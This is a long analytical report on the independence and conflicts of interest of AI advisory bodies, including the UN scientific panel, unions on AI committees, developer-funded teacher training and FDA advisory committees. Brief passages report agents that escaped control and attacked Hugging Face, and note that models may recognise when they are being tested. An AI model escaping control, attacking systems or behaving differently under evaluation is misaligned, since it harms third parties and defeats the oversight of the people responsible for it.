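The preliminary report is critical of developers as a group. The panel wrote that companies largely design their own safety tests, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It concluded that without the kind of independent assessment that drugs and aircraft go through, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". It added that developers set their own thresholds for what is too dangerous to release, without outside verification.

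But the report contains no adverse finding in the sense used here, because it does not attribute a failing to any named developer. It does name companies when describing their size or their models' abilities.

| Subject | Content of the passage | Company named? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding software flaws | An AI model discovered faults that had survived for decades | Yes, Anthropic |
| Revenue | Annualised revenue of AI companies passed $70 billion | Yes, including Anthropic and OpenAI |
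| Market concentration | Single suppliers hold 80% or more of some markets | Yes, including Nvidia |
| Death of a 14-year-old | A chatbot failed to respond safely to a boy in distress | No |
| A presidential election | A platform reportedly favoured one candidate, which it disputed | No |
| Safety testing | Developers largely design their own tests | No |

The panel may have had good reasons to leave out some of the names. The chatbot case comes from testimony to the US Congress, and the panel refers to lawsuits whose allegations a court might still reject. But the panel repeated the mother's account in detail and left out only the name of the company. The testimony was public and a reader can find the name within minutes, so the omission mainly spared the company from being named by the UN in connection with the death.

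Nothing in the report's disclaimers prevents such a mention. They only caution that information about specific companies does not imply official endorsement.

The panel's choice of words also makes criticism less direct. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that the panel's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who build them. A reader could conclude that a chatbot had learned to flatter its users by itself, when a company had trained and released it. Salvaggio points to a better sentence in the same report, which traces harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

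The panel published its report ten days before OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed its own incidents at the end of July, so the lack of criticism of either company over escaped agents is not a sign of timidity. After the Hugging Face attack, Bengio, the panel's co-chair, publicly questioned how companies train agents. This was a statement by one member, but it concerned a particular company's conduct and he made it within about two months.

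The panel treats governments similarly. It cites a study of 37 countries which found that language models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, but it names none of those countries. It also warns of population-wide surveillance by governments and businesses without naming any. It mentions the US and China mostly as the places where the companies and the computing power are.

The sponsor's founding resolution also limits the panel to the non-military domain, so it cannot assess developers' work for armed forces, including any weapons or targeting software. This gap would exist even if every member were willing to criticise developers.

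### Developers' evidence and members' own research

Tucker and colleagues' sharpest criticism is that the panel faults developers for assessing themselves, then relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them. Several passages in the report support this criticism. The report presents a rise in the best score on FrontierMath from 19% to 88% as a sign of progress but does not mention that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development. Its figures for Humanity's Last Exam, another hard test, come from Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers.

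The box on Anthropic's Mythos model is the clearest case. It cites Anthropic's own announcement and a post by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. The Mozilla post supports the claim that Firefox's monthly security fixes rose from 20–30 to 423. The box gives no separate source for the 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, the 16-year-old flaw in video software, or Mythos's 83.1% score on a cybersecurity benchmark.

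The panel has no laboratory, and only the developer had tested some of these abilities when the panel was writing, so it could not avoid relying on developers' results. On the page after its chart of rising benchmark scores, the panel warns that models can memorise answers and may recognise when they are being tested. It could also easily have marked which figures came from a company with a product to sell.

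Another complaint is that the panel smoothed over disagreement, although the General Assembly told it to document disagreements as well as consensus. Tucker and colleagues quote the panel as admitting that "no member endorses every point". The panel's actual wording is weaker, stating that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Either way, readers cannot find out who disagreed or about what.

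The panel did better at presenting disagreements among outside researchers, at least in economics. It gives estimates of AI's effect on productivity that start below 1% over ten years, as well as a scenario of full automation in which output grows about tenfold. It cites both an American study that found young workers losing jobs and a Danish one that found almost no effect. Researchers also disagree about the danger of losing control of AI systems, but the panel gives no comparable account of the opposing view on that question.

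Tucker and colleagues also thought that the report gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of its best-known members. That criticism is only partly fair, because two of the eight headings in the main chapter on evidence deal mostly with the abilities of frontier models or control over them, and the rest cover subjects such as market concentration, neglected languages, disinformation and children's rights.

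Members' own research appears often, and on more subjects than catastrophic risk. The panel cites Bengio's International AI Safety Report at least seven times and lists it twice in its references, under different numbers. The box on why language models write fluent falsehoods comes from an essay by Bernhard Schölkopf, a panel member, and a colleague. Another member, Anna Korhonen, co-wrote the paper behind the estimate that more than 1,000 languages have the foundations for use in AI.

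This is normal when a body recruits leading researchers, and the reference list has 386 entries. But it makes outside review more important, and the panel postponed wider consultation with external experts until after publication.

### The UN's own proposals

The panel is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it, but its report describes its sponsor's plans favourably. The report starts from the premise that the UN is "the foremost global forum on transboundary risks of this scale". It calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and suggests that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres proposed, may help countries that cannot build AI alone.

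These are short passages in a long document, and the proposals may well be good, but their origin is less clear. UN staff may have suggested them, since nine people from UN bodies served as rapporteurs, or members who had applied to work for the UN may already have believed in the UN.

*UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (McNeil, 2026) takes the second possibility further. McNeil traces a consistent UN position since 2019 that countries must adopt AI to develop and that private investment will make this possible. He argues that the panel shares this position even though it warns that a handful of firms hold too much power. Poorer countries would mostly have to buy computing power and expertise from the same firms.

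If McNeil is right, no one at the UN needed to edit the report, because the panel and its sponsor shared a view of what AI was for, and this view happens to suit the developers. His argument is weaker because the panel's optimism has other sources, including medical evidence such as the use of AI to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that can cause blindness.

### The conflict-of-interest allegation

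Ahmed (2026) reported in Byline Times on 25 September that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The word "conflicts" in the article's title, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, can cover anything from a distant connection to a serious breach.

Whether such a tie is a conflict depends on what the donor still has at stake. Somebody who once gave OpenAI a grant and expects nothing in return has little reason to care what the panel writes about the company. A donor who owns Anthropic shares and pays for a member's laboratory would have a financial interest in Anthropic's reputation and some power over the member's budget. That member should at least not work on passages about Anthropic. As Oweke notes, industry funds much of AI research, so a panel of leading researchers will almost inevitably have some indirect ties to it.

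How the UN learned of the ties also matters, because its rules require members to disclose interests that could create a conflict. If members had declared these ties in advance, an acknowledgement from the UN might mean only that the disclosure system had worked, but if the UN first heard of them from a journalist, that system had failed.

Ahmed's summary says the panel had "assessed" the companies, which is too strong, because the panel reviewed research and did not judge any single company. Any influence from the companies would therefore show up in what the panel emphasised. The most relevant passage is the Mythos box, which reports Anthropic's achievements partly on Anthropic's word. But a conflict of interest is not needed to explain the box. Mythos was the most discussed AI model of the spring, and the box also stresses the danger of such abilities and the power they give to the companies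 that control them.

### The International AI Safety Report

The older project has a simpler structure, and Britain's AI Security Institute supplies its secretariat. Its first edition, the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in May 2024, shortly before the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* (2024) presented the report as the first independent international scientific report on the subject, backed by more than 30 nations, the EU and the UN.

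Governments take part in the report through an expert advisory panel. The UK government's July 2025 list of panel members, *International AI Safety Report*, has places for nominees of 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Australia and the Philippines had not yet nominated anyone. Some nominees were academics, but many were officials. The American nominee was a lawyer in the Commerce Department, which houses the US testing centre, and the British nominee was the chief scientific adviser in the ministry that ran the AI Security Institute. Japan nominated the chief technology officer of Sony.

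These nominees advise the chair on the report's content, but the list does not give them the right to approve it. Governments can therefore argue with Bengio but have no formal veto, and he does not need 30 governments to agree on the wording. The list also commits the advisers to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries, and does not explain how an adviser can put an objection on record. On that description, an official who lost an argument over a passage would still be expected to publicise it.

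This protects the text from governments reasonably well, but it makes the report depend heavily on one person's judgement. Bengio is a respected scientist with firm and well-known views on the dangers of AI, and readers who distrust those views can point out that he chairs the project. On the UN panel, he has a co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, and 38 other members to persuade.

The overlap between the two bodies goes beyond Bengio. Balaraman Ravindran, an Indian computer scientist, was on the 2025 list of advisers and is now a member of the UN panel. Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on the same list. Spain's nominee, Nuria Oliver, and Bengio were both among the chairs who drafted the EU code of practice.

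Few people know the subject well and have time for such work, so some overlap is unavoidable. But the overlap makes agreement between the two reports only weak confirmation of what they say. For example, the UN panel's statement that safety depends on developers' goodwill cites Bengio's other report. A minister who reads the same warning in both documents might mistake it for two independent judgements.

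### Why the climate panel works differently

At the IPCC, governments help decide which questions the scientists examine. They also review drafts and then approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The scientists remain responsible for assessing the evidence and for the integrity of the conclusions. Tucker and colleagues consider line-by-line approval the IPCC's most serious independence problem, ahead of its funding.

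The main argument for line-by-line approval is that governments cannot easily dismiss a summary they have agreed to. The procedure also slows the work down. An IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate science has become more politicised. The UN's AI panel produced its preliminary report in four months. AI models change so quickly that a report on a six-year cycle would describe systems no longer in use.

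Line-by-line approval would also make adverse findings much less likely. The leading developers are nearly all American or Chinese, and both governments would take part in the approval. Each would have a reason to object to any sentence that criticised one of its own companies by name, and the easiest compromise would be to criticise nobody. The AI panel's first report did not criticise anyone by name either, although its members were free to do so. They could still do so in the next annual report, which they are due to present in New York in 2027.

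The UN panel's freedom has drawbacks. No government has committed itself to the findings, and the United States voted against the panel's membership. Tucker and colleagues also found it unclear whether the panel sets its own agenda, since it has to publish in time for the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose date politicians choose. The rules let the panel issue briefs on subjects it chooses, and those briefs are the best available test of whether it will raise something its sponsor would prefer to avoid.

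### A UN commission with company executives

The AI for Good Global Commission, a project of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, a week after the panel's report. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*, which draws on reporting by Axios. The commission's first members included Andy Jassy of Amazon, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, along with politicians and officials from several countries.

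The commission's stated aims are to build AI infrastructure, speed up the use of AI in areas such as health and education, and ensure trust and safety. It does not claim to judge developers independently, so its membership is less of a problem than that of Trump's science council, which has to write a report on AI risk. Readers will also know which companies' executives helped to write anything the commission publishes.

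The two UN bodies are hard to keep separate. The telecommunications agency that convened the commission of executives also supplies staff to the scientific panel's secretariat, and Salesforce and Microsoft each have a senior executive on the commission and an employee on the panel. Because companies can put their views to the UN through the commission, there is less reason to give their employees seats on the panel that assesses the evidence about them.

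## Trade unions on AI committees

A trade union's delegate to an AI committee takes instructions from the union and openly represents workers' interests, whereas members of the UN's scientific panel promise not to take instructions from anyone. An appointed expert may have unstated loyalties to a funder or former employer, but the other committee members know whose interests a union delegate represents.

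A government that dislikes a union's criticism also has little power to cut its funding or replace its leaders. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) has about 1.8 million members and charges its local branches $20.43 a month per member, under the bylaws printed for its convention (AFT, 2026). At the full rate that would bring in about $440 million a year, though some members pay less. Delegates elect the president every two years, and the election rules in AFT's *Committee Reports on Constitutional Amendments and Resolutions* (2026) bar candidates from accepting any support from people outside the union.

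However, the minister usually decides which union gets a seat and how many seats there are, and unions often get only one. On a committee of 27, a single vote changes the result only when the other 26 members split 13 to 13. That would happen about 15% of the time if each of them were equally likely to vote either way, and about 0.4% of the time if each had a 75% chance of opposing the union. Real members persuade one another and vote in blocs, so these figures are a rough guide, but a union with one seat will seldom win a contested vote.

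| Body | Union places | Right to vote | Main public criticism by the union |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US National AI Advisory Committee | 1 of 27 | Yes | Mostly made elsewhere, including at Senate forums |
| NIST's AI consortium | 1 of more than 200 | No say over what NIST publishes | Little public trace |
| European AI standards committee, JTC 21 | Observer, with experts in working groups | No | Fees and access to national standards bodies |
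| Canada's AI Strategy Task Force | At least 1 of about 27 | Members mostly reported separately | Rushed process that favoured companies |

### The AFL-CIO in Washington

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, had one seat on the National AI Advisory Committee. According to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, Amanda Ballantyne, who ran the federation's Technology Institute, held it. She had the same vote as the members who worked for developers. But the committee mostly advised government agencies, so even many more seats would have given a union few chances there to criticise a company.

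The Technology Institute was also a provisional member of the consortium that NIST launched in early 2024 to support its new AI testing centre. Members offered expertise, but NIST decided what to publish.

The federation said more elsewhere. Ballantyne testified before Congress and took part in several of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, according to Data & Society. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held these meetings with company heads, researchers and campaigners in 2023. At one of them, the AFL-CIO's president, Liz Shuler, described the experience of Ed Stackhouse, a rater who tested Google's search and AI products. According to UCWGA's *CODE-CWA Member Brings Worker Voice to Senate AI Forum*, she argued that Google's working conditions affected the quality and reliability of its AI-generated search results.

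This complaint was about a named developer's product, so it was closer to an adverse finding than the national committee's recommendations were. Stackhouse belonged to a union of workers at Google's parent company, so the AFL-CIO did not need Google's permission to hear from him. Testing institutes depend on developers for access to models, but a union can learn about some faults from members who build, check or use the models. It will learn more about pay, monitoring and unreliable output than about whether a model can help make a weapon.

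### A place without a vote in Europe

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) is one of the four organisations that take part in European standards work without a vote. According to a presentation by CEN and CENELEC (2026), it may see the working documents and comment during both the public enquiry and the formal vote. It may also submit an opinion on a draft standard, a right CEN and CENELEC give only to these four organisations.

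ETUC has used these rights mainly to take part in the committee's work. Its experts worked on the risk management and quality management standards, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. Both standards will apply to high-risk AI that employers use in the workplace. ETUC also provides the secretariat for the committee's newsletter on wider participation, ETUC's *Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). It also has liaison status with the international committee on AI standards, again without a vote.

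A union can influence a vote only through its national delegation. ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2024) reports that Belgian unions wrote to their minister of economic affairs to protest that standards bodies in Belgium and several other countries were open only to those who paid an annual fee. In a resolution, ETUC (2024) argued that the openness of the whole system depended largely on the access unions and others had at national level.

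ETUC has publicly criticised the terms of entry, but its reports on the AI standards are mild. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, which covers a November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen that ETUC attended, mostly describes progress and delays. A published opinion against one of the drafts would be much better evidence that ETUC is willing to dissent.

Members' dues also matter less to ETUC's standards work than to the AFT, because that work draws on ETUC's yearly grant from the European Commission. The grant makes ETUC partly dependent on the Commission, but it probably doesn't discourage ETUC from criticising developers, since a union that never objected would be a poor use of the money.

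### Canada's task force

Canada has the clearest case of a union criticising a government that had given it a seat on an advisory panel. On 26 September 2025, the federal government launched an AI Strategy Task Force as part of a 30-day "national sprint" to advise the AI minister, Evan Solomon (Government of Canada, 2025). *AI Strategy Taskforce*, the membership list published by the industry department (ISED), describes the members as experts from industry, academia and civil society who would consult their own networks. One member represented the Canadian Union of Public Employees (CUPE).

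Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, thought the task force was "skewed towards industry voices", Darpan Magazine reported. In her article, *Consultation on Canada's New AI Strategy*, she counted 26 members, only three of whom were to work on safe AI and public trust, and found no expert on labour. Darpan Magazine reported 27 members. The government may have added CUPE's member after publishing its first list, which would explain the missing labour expert and the different totals.

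Soon after the sprint ended, CUPE criticised the process in a letter to Solomon dated 14 November. CUPE (2025) wrote that consultations without broader representation "lack legitimacy" and that many of the questions put to the public seemed to favour "the interests of AI corporations". It asked for more experts on privacy, human rights, bias and the effects of AI on work. In a summary on its website, CUPE acknowledged that it had a representative on the task force. The union risked little by criticising the process, because its income did not depend on Solomon and the task force's main work was over.

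Task force members delivered 32 reports, according to the government's *Summary of Inputs*, so most of them apparently wrote their own, and CUPE does not seem to have been outvoted. This meant the union did not have to agree on a text with company executives, but also that the minister could choose which reports to follow. In a March 2026 brief to a Senate committee, CUPE (2026) was still asking for consultations on AI to include a wide range of unions and civil-society groups. The Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, a union of government professionals, wants seats for unions on the government's separate AI advisory committee, which it says has only scientific and business members.

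In the *Open letter on Canada's AI strategy* (2025), other critics from civil-society groups and academia rejected the sprint and told ministers to extend it to 2 February 2026, appoint a more representative task force and rewrite the survey. They launched their own People's Consultation on AI on 21 January 2026, as described in ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI*. It is not clear how many unions took part. The government emphasised that more than 11,300 people and organisations had answered its survey, making it the largest public consultation in the industry department's history, but the size of the response does not answer the complaint that the questions were biased.

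CUPE kept its seat and criticised the process. This was probably better for the union than walking out, because it could still submit its views and nobody could dismiss its letter as coming from an outsider. But its presence also let the government claim that civil society had a place on the task force.

### New York and Maine

New York's FutureWorks Commission shows how a labour expert differs from a union delegate. Governor Kathy Hochul appointed Alexander Colvin, dean of Cornell University's School of Industrial and Labor Relations, to the 20-member body, according to *Cornell labor expert tapped for New York commission on AI* (2026). Colvin may know more about employment law than most union officials, but no union can instruct or recall him, and he does not have to answer to members who lose their jobs. The commission's recommendations are due by the end of 2026, Allwork.Space reported,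 so it is too early to judge whether it will criticise employers or developers.

The Public Employees Federation, which represents New York State employees, held its own summit on AI in the state workforce, its third, on 2 June 2026 (PEF, 2026). The union chose the subject and invited legislators, academics, industry leaders and the state's chief information officer. Its president, Wayne Spence, told them that AI "must not come at the price of union jobs". Officials who attended heard the union's demands but had no duty to reply to them.

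Sam Boss of the Maine AFL-CIO was the only labour representative on a 21-member AI task force in the state, according to the organisation. He asked workers in every sector to tell him about their experiences of AI. One person cannot know how hospitals, warehouses and town halls all use the technology, but a union's network partly makes up for that.

### What Microsoft offered the AFL-CIO

Governments find it hard to influence unions through money, but some unions have accepted help from developers. Microsoft (2023) announced a partnership with the AFL-CIO that December, while Ballantyne was on the national committee. Microsoft would teach union leaders and workers about AI, and hold "labor summits" where they could give feedback to its product developers. The two would jointly support laws on training, apprenticeships and technical education. Microsoft did not announce a sum of money.

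The most valuable part for the federation was probably a "neutrality framework", under which Microsoft agreed to respect employees' right to join the federation's member unions. This extended an existing agreement covering workers at Microsoft's video game companies. Employers often campaign hard against unions, so a large company's promise not to do so can bring in members and their dues. A union that receives this kind of help has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even if the company never gives it money. Little was known about the terms beyond the press release, even according to a favourable article in Social Europe.

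It is difficult to show that the partnership changed what the AFL-CIO said. Three months before the partnership, Shuler had taken a complaint about Google to the Senate. When she announced the deal, she praised Microsoft's "embrace of workers' expertise". In 2025 the federation published an agenda demanding protection for jobs and limits on AI at work. It also signed a joint letter, published by the Economic Policy Institute, that urged Congress to pass a strong federal framework. These demands would bind Microsoft, but they are about the industry in general.

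The arrangement also suggests that a union's interests may not be fully declared. A partnership with a developer gives the union a second interest, which a US committee would not check if it appointed the union's delegate as a representative. This partnership became known only because both sides wanted publicity.

### The teachers' academy

On 8 July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York, funded with $23 million over five years from three developers. Microsoft is providing $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000 (Gecker 2025, *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training*). The academy aims to train 400,000 teachers. The National Education Association, the largest American teachers' union, received a $325,000 grant from Microsoft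 for online courses.

Both unions set similar conditions, requiring that educators design and lead the training, that the unions own the material, and that sessions include tools from more than one company. AFT's *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, a resolution of its executive council, promised teachers strong representation on the academy's decision-making bodies. The council adopted it two weeks after the public announcement, so its members were endorsing a project the union's leaders had already launched.

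The academy depends heavily on the developers, but the AFT does not. The grant is worth $4.6 million a year, about 1% of the union's dues income if every member paid in full, or 2% if it collected half that.

Some members thought the damage was already done. Teachers' unions in Los Angeles and San Francisco passed resolutions against the money on 17 September 2025. On 4 October their state federation, CFT (2025), called the money "a massive conflict of interest" that undermined members' attempts to keep untested AI tools out of classrooms. It barred its staff and officers from taking pay from education technology companies or attending events they sponsored, and required them to get its executive council's approval before taking part in any AFT project with company funding. This was the closest anyone came to a walkout, though the Californians were boycotting a programme of their own national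 union, not a government committee.

CFT also demanded full disclosure of the AFT's legal and financial arrangements with the companies. Its sources included a blog, *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), which reconstructed the deals partly from press releases. The AFT's members were in much the same position as outsiders trying to work out who belongs to JTC 21.

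### The AFT before and after the money

The AFT's president, Randi Weingarten, had been suspicious of technology companies long before the academy, and she became more critical after it opened.

| Date | What the AFT or Weingarten said or did |
| --- | --- |
| January 2024 | Says that "big tech tried to replace us" and is still trying |
| July 2025 | Launches the academy, thanks the companies and describes AI as holding "tremendous promise but huge challenges" |
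| October 2025 | Says that "there is no one else who is helping us with this" |
| May 2026 | Proposes a tax on large technology companies and a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools |
| July 2026 | Convention adopts the May plan |
| September 2026 | Signs binding privacy terms with Microsoft; talks with OpenAI and Anthropic continue |

In May 2026 Weingarten said that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the academy's curriculum (Sparks, 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). She also said that they had been slow to accept its safety and privacy standards because they would have to change their products. In September Michael Mulgrew, who leads the New York City union that hosts the academy, supported the city's one-year ban on most pupils' use of AI tools.

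The developers' funding did not silence the union, which proposed taxing them. Its harsher tone may have come partly from the members' revolt, since Weingarten faced re-election in July 2026 and the Californian resolutions had shown her where the opposition lay. If so, members' power over their officers worked as it should. But public worry about AI and children was also growing, and she might have changed course without pressure from members.

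The companies probably cared more about reaching teachers than about keeping the union quiet. At a three-hour workshop in San Antonio that Gecker attended, about 50 teachers made lesson plans with tools including ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. A trainer told them that AI, "like it or not", was part of their world. Developers gain from this training even if the union criticises them in Washington, because teachers may trust the tools more after learning them at a union event than after a sales pitch.

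The AFT's defence is that it had little choice. In its *National Academy for AI Instruction FAQs* (2025), it told members that the partnership came from "strategic necessity, not blind trust", and that the federal government had made clear it did not want the union's voice. Weingarten also pointed out that she had approached the companies and that schools lacked the companies' money. The argument is reasonable, because the government was itself urging technology companies to pay for AI training in schools, and refusing would probably have left teachers with courses that the companies designed alone. But the AFT was independent of the government partly because the government had shut it out, and its case shows how losing influence with government can push a union towards developers.

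The American Federation of Teachers' (AFT) convention in July 2026 did not settle the argument over the union's ties to AI companies. Delegates adopted the executive council's resolution, which called for research on AI "free from corporate influence or industry funding" but also promised to promote the academy that industry funds. A rival resolution from the Washington Teachers' Union stated that the AFT had grown too close to the companies, which made it "harder to demand strict regulations". The rival resolution is missing from the AFT's *Resolutions adopted at Convention 2026* (2026).

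Delegates may never have voted on the resolution. The relevant committee listed it fifth of six, and the convention adopted only the first three. The fourth was a tribute to a labour scholar who had died, which delegates are unlikely to have rejected, so the convention most likely ran out of time. Delegates did re-elect Weingarten for a tenth term (Sparks, 2026, *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities*), but people choose a president for many reasons besides her policy on AI.

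The union's strongest result came from bargaining. In September Microsoft signed a 30-page agreement that bars it from training AI models on student and teacher data, with exceptions for safety. Sparks (2026), in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, reports that the agreement also provides for audits, requires Microsoft to report data breaches within 72 hours and bans chatbots that simulate relationships with students. Microsoft may still use data about how people use its tools, with identifying details removed, to "improve products", though researchers have shown that AI can often re-identify people from such data.

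No committee described here has obtained terms this specific from a named developer. But Microsoft's agreement is with the academy, and Microsoft provides more than half of the academy's $23 million. If a school finds that the company has broken the terms, the academy may have to take action against its largest funder.

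## What drug-approval and drug-policy advisers show about dependence

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI panel members' ties to developers affect their judgements, so it is unknown how far developers' money changes advice on AI. The nearest evidence shows only that such ties exist. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 paper on AI policy did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors, one of whom was Meta's vice-president of AI research. They might have written the same paper without their business interests.

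Two older advisory systems provide better evidence. Researchers have measured how members of American drug-approval committees vote when they have a financial interest in the result, and a British minister explained in writing why he had dismissed his chief adviser on illegal drugs.

### Financial ties and votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medicine may go on sale, often after consulting a committee of outside experts. The experts discuss the evidence in public and usually vote on set questions, such as whether the FDA should approve the drug, but the agency makes the final decision. Members declare their financial interests on a confidential form before each meeting. If the FDA finds a conflict, it can exclude the member or grant a waiver because it needs that person's expertise, as GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) explains.

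Genevieve Pham-Kanter, then at Drexel University, conducted the largest study of these votes. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), she analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She used a statistical model to estimate how one factor changed the odds of a vote for the applicant, the company whose drug the committee was considering, while holding other factors constant.

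Her results are odds ratios, which are hard to picture, so the last column of the table converts them into percentages, assuming that members without ties vote for the applicant 65% of the time.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | p-value | Votes for the applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | | 65% |
| Applicant and its competitors | 1.16 | 0.48 | 68% |
| Applicant only | 1.49 | 0.03 | 73% |
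| Seat on an advisory board, for the applicant only | 4.97 | 0.005 | 90% |

Members with a financial interest only in the applicant were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with interests in both the applicant and its competitors did not vote detectably differently from members with no financial interests. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that this could be because someone with several paying clients depends less on any one of them, or because such people are different, perhaps more expert or more sceptical. She also warned that a biased member might collect extra ties to look unbiased.

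The evidence for a difference between the two groups is weak. A rough calculation from the published p-values suggests that a gap as large as that between 1.49 and 1.16 would arise by chance about a third of the time, even if both kinds of tie had the same effect. The data show fairly well that exclusive ties are associated with favourable votes, but they don't show that additional ties cancel the bias.

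The advisory-board result is much larger but also imprecise, with a plausible range from about 1.6 to 15. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, The Milbank Quarterly's press release on the study, does not list advisory boards among the most common ties, so the estimate probably rests on few votes. Companies also choose their advisers, and may choose researchers who already think well of the drug. In that case, the seat would reflect the member's opinion rather than cause it.

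The effect on decisions was probably small. At the median meeting about 13% of members had a conflict, which is roughly two people on a committee of 14. If both had ties only to the applicant, and each was eight percentage points more likely to vote yes as a result, together they would add about a sixth of a vote. This fits an earlier study of 221 meetings by the watchdog Public Citizen, which found a "weak relationship" between some ties and votes and concluded that excluding members with those ties would not have changed the outcomes, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. Neither analysis covers what members say in the discussion, which may sway colleagues who have no ties.

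### What later studies found

Later research is mixed. Khan, Elsolh and colleagues (2021), in *Characteristics and conflicts of interest at Food and Drug Administration Gastrointestinal Drug Advisory Committee meetings*, examined 476 votes at 34 meetings of one committee and found no link between members' ties to the applicant and their votes. But only 33 of those votes came from members with such ties. The estimated odds ratio was 1.18, with a range from 0.56 to 2.39, so the result is compatible with no effect and with Pham-Kanter's estimate of 1.49.

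Khan and colleagues also cite two studies that found no association, one of cancer-drug meetings from 2000 to 2014 and one of all FDA committees from 2008 to 2014. One possible reason is that the rules had become stricter. Congress capped the number of waivers in 2007, though it removed the cap in 2012. On the gastrointestinal committee, members with ties cast about a third of the votes before 2006 and about a tenth or less afterwards.

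Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether financial ties influence members' votes. The evidence was much clearer for public speakers, who testify at meetings but don't vote. Speakers with financial ties had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies pay some speakers' travel and hotel bills, and the FDA encourages speakers to disclose financial ties but can't require it.

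Public representatives on advisory panels can also have indirect financial ties to industry. The FDA's drug committees normally include one patient representative and one consumer representative. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38%, at least one of these representatives was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group's donors included the applicant. They did not measure whether these ties changed any votes. A government that reserves a seat on an AI panel for a union or a consumer group could ask about the organisation's funding as well as the delegate's shares.

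### The cost of excluding experts

The main argument against strict rules is that companies have often hired the people who know most about a drug. Cooper and Golec (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found a weak link between ties and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, and the opposite link under a broader one. They also report that the 2007 law sharply reduced members' average expertise and unintentionally increased votes for approval. If that is right, removing people with ties made the committees less critical of the companies, perhaps because less expert members found it harder to spot the weaknesses in an application.

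Their earlier joint report, *FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec, 2015), deserves more caution. It compared members' votes with the FDA's final decisions and found that members with conflicts of interest were about 40% less likely to disagree with an approval. But the FDA decides after hearing the committee, and may itself be wrong, so agreement with it is a doubtful measure of good judgement. The institute at George Mason University that published the report had a Pfizer lawyer on the board that reviews its work.

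Waivers let the FDA keep an expert who has a conflict of interest while telling the public about the conflict. In January 2025 it allowed a member who owned shares worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing companies to join a meeting on a treatment for leg pain. It published the waiver beforehand and explained its reasons at the start of the meeting. Cancer specialists needed 24 waivers between June 2018 and September 2024, while the two committees on opioids needed one between June 2018 and May 2025, which suggests that the FDA uses waivers where experts without ties are scarce. However, in 2019 the FDA withdrew its guidance on how it judges conflicts, and GAO found in March 2026 that it had still not replaced it.

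A sponsor that wants to get rid of a panel can also use conflict-of-interest rules to justify it. The US health secretary dismissed the government's vaccine committee in 2025, citing its members' financial conflicts. *Gold standard research*, an opinion article in a medical journal, calls that reason untrue.

A government can also avoid criticism less visibly by no longer consulting its advisers. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the FDA followed its committees' votes in most cases between 2010 and 2021, but consulted them less often over time. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the side that favoured approval.

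### The dismissal of David Nutt

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at the University of Bristol, chaired Britain's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, whose unpaid members advise ministers on illegal drugs. In a July 2009 lecture at King's College London, he said that smoking cannabis created only a "relatively small risk" of psychotic illness (Corbyn, 2009, *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*). The government had recently moved cannabis up from class C to class B. Nutt also cited a 2007 Lancet paper in which he and colleagues had ranked alcohol as more harmful than most class B drugs and all class C ones (Institute of Alcohol Studies, *Prof David Nutt sacked from Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs*).

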